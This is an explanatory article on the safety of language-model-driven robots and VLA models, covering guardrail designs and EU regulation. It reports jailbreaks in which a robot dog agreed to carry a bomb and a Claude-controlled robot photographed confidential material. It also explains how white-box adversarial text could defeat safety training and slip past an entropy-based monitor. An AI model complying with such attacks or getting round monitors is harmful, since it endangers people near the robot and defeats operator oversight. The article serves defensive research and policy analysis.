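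SafeVLA comes closest to an attack test in an experiment with garbled instructions. Success at navigation fell from 86.5% to 29.6%, but violations rose only from 1.85 to 2.55 per episode, so the model mostly failed safely. That is encouraging, but random garbling is much weaker than text an attacker finds by searching with access to the model's parameters. Such a search could directly target the safe behaviour, which is stored in those same parameters.

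Researchers have also begun to combine the two approaches. In *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a barrier filter monitors the robot during training and records the corrections it would have made, and the model learns from them. The robot then works without the filter, which avoids the delay at each step but removes the one component that could still limit the arm if adversarial text took control of the model.

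## Pappas's case for robot safety that depends on context

In April 2026, Pappas and eight co-authors argued in *Science Robotics* that a robot's safety limits have to depend on its surroundings. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) calls for layered guardrails that take context into account, because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions. Pappas is the senior author, and five of his co-authors also worked on the 2025 attack on VLA models.

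### Why a reasonable request can be dangerous

In Penn Engineering's announcement of the paper, Pappas says that research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, has made substantial progress on chatbots but not on robots. He gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Robots, he says, need "the judgment to recognize when a reasonable request becomes dangerous" because of what is in the room. Researchers use the term contextual safety for the idea that whether a movement is safe depends on where it happens.

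A filter that reads only the instruction can't distinguish the two cases, because "pour the water" is the same text in both. The motion may be the same too. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher and co-author of the paper, notes in his own article, *AI robots can go rogue* (2026), that the tilt, flow rate and trajectory need not change when a child's hand replaces the mug. A safety check therefore needs information about the hand and the water as well as the arm.

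Pappas gave another example to the Greek news agency APE-MPE a few days after the paper appeared, in an interview that ran in Fast Forward's *Researchers Study the Safety of AI-Powered Robots*. He said that a command to cross at a crosswalk may be safe, but the robot must interpret it according to its environment to carry it out safely. He called filtering at the physical level "something new and very difficult". He also expects future robots to have many layers of safety, as aeroplanes do.

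His public position has changed little since the first robot jailbreaks. In October 2024, he said that LLMs were "just not safe enough when integrated with the physical world" (Wojcik, 2024, *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*). In the 2026 interview, he questioned whether companies should be putting language models into robots so quickly, since thousands of these robots are already in use. He pointed to his group's defences, which are open-source so that companies can adopt them, and did not propose a ban.

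The jailbreaks support only part of the paper's argument. In one of the Penn tests, a four-legged robot named Benben refused to carry a bomb, but complied within two more commands. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, from the Physical AI Safety Institute, describes an experiment in which Claude, steering a robot, photographed confidential material and gave it to the user. Both results suggest that refusals learned in text break down easily when the model controls a robot. But delivering a bomb is dangerous anywhere, so Benben's failure reveals little about contextual judgement. The tests by Sun and colleagues are more relevant to that, since models usually went ahead with hazardous tasks even when the prompt named the objects involved.

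Adversarial text poses a different problem, because an attacker who controls a VLA model's action tokens is not making a request for the model to judge. Better judgement inside the model may therefore not change the outcome, but judgement in a separate component still could.

### The three lines of defence against adversarial text

The paper proposes explicit rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that includes information about safety. Penn Engineering describes these as complementary. Some would probably work much better than others against text that controls a robot's movements.

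Developers would put the rules, sometimes called an AI constitution, in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives with every request. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a method in which AI models write rules to counter specific undesirable situations, rather than starting from abstract laws like Isaac Asimov's. An automatic process then amends the rules, which tends to make them more general and can improve scores on a safety benchmark.

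Such rules could help an LLM planner, but they suit a VLA model poorly because imitation training teaches it to follow short instructions, not to weigh them against a list of principles. Extra text may even stop the model from working, as adding a reason to the prompt did with OpenVLA-OFT. The rules would also share the model's input with the attacker's text, and an attacker with white-box access could search for text that works despite them.

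Checks at several stages are more promising, but a VLA model leaves fewer places to put them. Hamed Hassani, another co-author, says that safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end", though with a VLA model it may have to. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a "decision gate" that screens plans and an "action gate" that limits commands before they reach the motors. When they apply this design to an arm run by a VLA model, the decision gate has no plan to screen, so the action gate becomes the main safeguard. They acknowledge that this mainly protects against physical dangers such as collisions.

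To compensate, they would monitor how uncertain the model is about each action token, and have the robot slow down or pull back when uncertainty is high. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the probability that the model gives to bin i. With 256 bins, H is 8 bits if all bins are equally likely and 0 if one bin has probability 1. This could catch ordinary confusion, such as which of several objects is the red cup. It may not catch an attack, because successful adversarial text makes the attacker's token the likely one. If the text raised that token's probability to 0.99 and the other 255 shared the rest equally, H would be only 0.16 bits. The monitor would not change the command at such a low H, so protection would depend on the limits in the action gate.

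The remaining defence is training, which can work well against ordinary instructions. In *HazardArena*, training on examples of refusal nearly eliminated unsafe completions. But, as with SafeVLA, a white-box attacker could search for text that defeats the training. Kim and colleagues object more generally that training puts no barrier between a model's decision and the motors, so nothing else stops the action if the model fails.

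An attacker might not need adversarial text. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects developers to run models on the robot itself to avoid delays and lost connections. It warns that this could make it easier for someone to remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. It also points out that safety data is much more expensive to collect for robots than for chatbots.

Safeguards can also block behaviour that people want. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) tested them in two case studies on vision-language models that generate forceful robot motion. The safeguards reduced both harmful and helpful handling of human bodies. This result is good evidence for Pappas's view that context matters. Pressing hard on someone's leg may be an assault or a way to stop bleeding, and a safeguard that can't distinguish them has to allow both or block both.

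### Should safety depend on a model's judgement?

Barez draws a different practical lesson from the kettle and wants "safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. RoboGuard and CORE do depend on that, because each uses a model to judge what is dangerous in a particular place, although ordinary computation then enforces that judgment.

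Barez's position follows a long tradition in robotics. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that autonomous robots rarely rely on a learned policy behaving correctly in all circumstances, and that stronger guarantees often require separating capability from safety. The approach also has a clear advantage against adversarial text, because if a laser scanner enforces the zone, no instruction can make it stop.

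But the same zone would stop a robot from handing someone a cup or helping a patient out of bed, and Barez himself expects robots to work in recovery wards and assist the elderly. It would also miss dangers that don't involve touching anyone, such as a soft toy on a hot stove. Alexander Robey, the first author of *Beyond alignment*, says that shutting a robot down at preset limits was often enough in the past because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. Risks are harder to anticipate when a robot works in kitchens and hospitals.

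Kim and colleagues divide these dangers into three types. Action safety covers collisions, joint limits and force. Decision safety concerns whether an action is appropriate in context, and human-centred safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy. They regard action safety as relatively well understood and largely manageable with control theory, so the newer problem is judging actions in context. Their view of action safety seems somewhat optimistic for VLA models, because many collisions still occurred even with the AEGIS barrier, mostly because of errors in perception.

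They also oppose building all of a robot's safety into one end-to-end model, partly because real-world data contains few catastrophic failures to learn from. They prefer separate modules that no command can bypass and that developers can update without retraining everything else. In their main example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop with the pan still in its hand. In their design, a monitoring module recognises the heat hazard and the action gate keeps the robot 1 m from the child, rather than the 0.3 m needed to avoid a collision. The robot slows down, goes around and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

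This is a plausible way to combine Pappas's concern with Barez's. The model sets the distance according to context, and a barrier that needs no judgement enforces it. Designers could also fix 0.3 m as a minimum and allow the model only to increase it. Someone who fooled the model could then remove the extra 0.7 m of clearance but not the first 0.3 m. A robot that has to touch people would still need an exception to the minimum, which attackers would presumably target.

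A second model used as a guardrail may also fail in the same situations as the robot's own model. Kim and colleagues warn that this can happen with models from different developers, because they may share training data and design choices. Suppose a robot's model misjudges 5% of scenes and its guardrail misjudges 10%. If the errors are independent, both fail in 0.5% of scenes. If the guardrail fails in every scene that fools the robot's model, both fail in 5%, and the guardrail adds no protection. Average failure rates from ordinary use would also be a poor guide to security, because an attacker can look for scenes where both fail.

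### Law and liability

Barez writes that current laws in the UK, US and EU "appear completely unprepared" for robots that people can trick this way. If one injures somebody, the blame might fall on the user who gave the command, the company that built the robot or the developer of the model. He says product liability, warranty and consumer protection laws are untested in such cases. He expects companies to favour rapid deployment over careful engineering until regulators assign liability.

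Companies building robot models and humanoids have raised more than $18.7 billion, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute, which claims that dedicated funding for the models' safety "rounds to zero". The institute is itself seeking donations, and its claim is too strong. A programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped fund *Beyond alignment*, and the agency describes directing robots in natural language as a critical challenge for safety.

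Barez is partly right about EU law. The EU's AI Act places obligations on AI systems it classes as high-risk, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed many of them. This amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. According to a European Parliament summary, the obligations will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU sectoral safety law.

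The rules for robots that count as machinery are less certain. The Omnibus exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement on the EU diplomatic service's website, the European Commission may instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the change as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

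Ståhl and Romani (2026) point out in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the Commission has until August 2028 to act. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but they argue that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. Ståhl and Romani also worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems as important as AI-supported braking. That definition may also affect how far the rules apply to a VLA model.

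"Completely unprepared" therefore overstates the problem in the EU, which has chosen a legal route for AI requirements on machinery but allowed a long delay. Pappas was milder in his interview, calling the AI Act pioneering but saying that robot applications would need deeper regulatory proposals. The Omnibus has since become law, and the exemption for machinery has widened that regulatory gap.

Barez's claims about the UK, the US and liability are harder to assess because he cites no statute or court case, but blame can clearly be difficult to assign. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. An attack on a VLA model could leave investigators in a similar position, because the model writes no plan and a recording of the arm's movements might not distinguish an attack from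 a malfunction. A log of every instruction would help, but an investigator could easily mistake an edit as small as those of Puthumanaillam and colleagues for a typing error.
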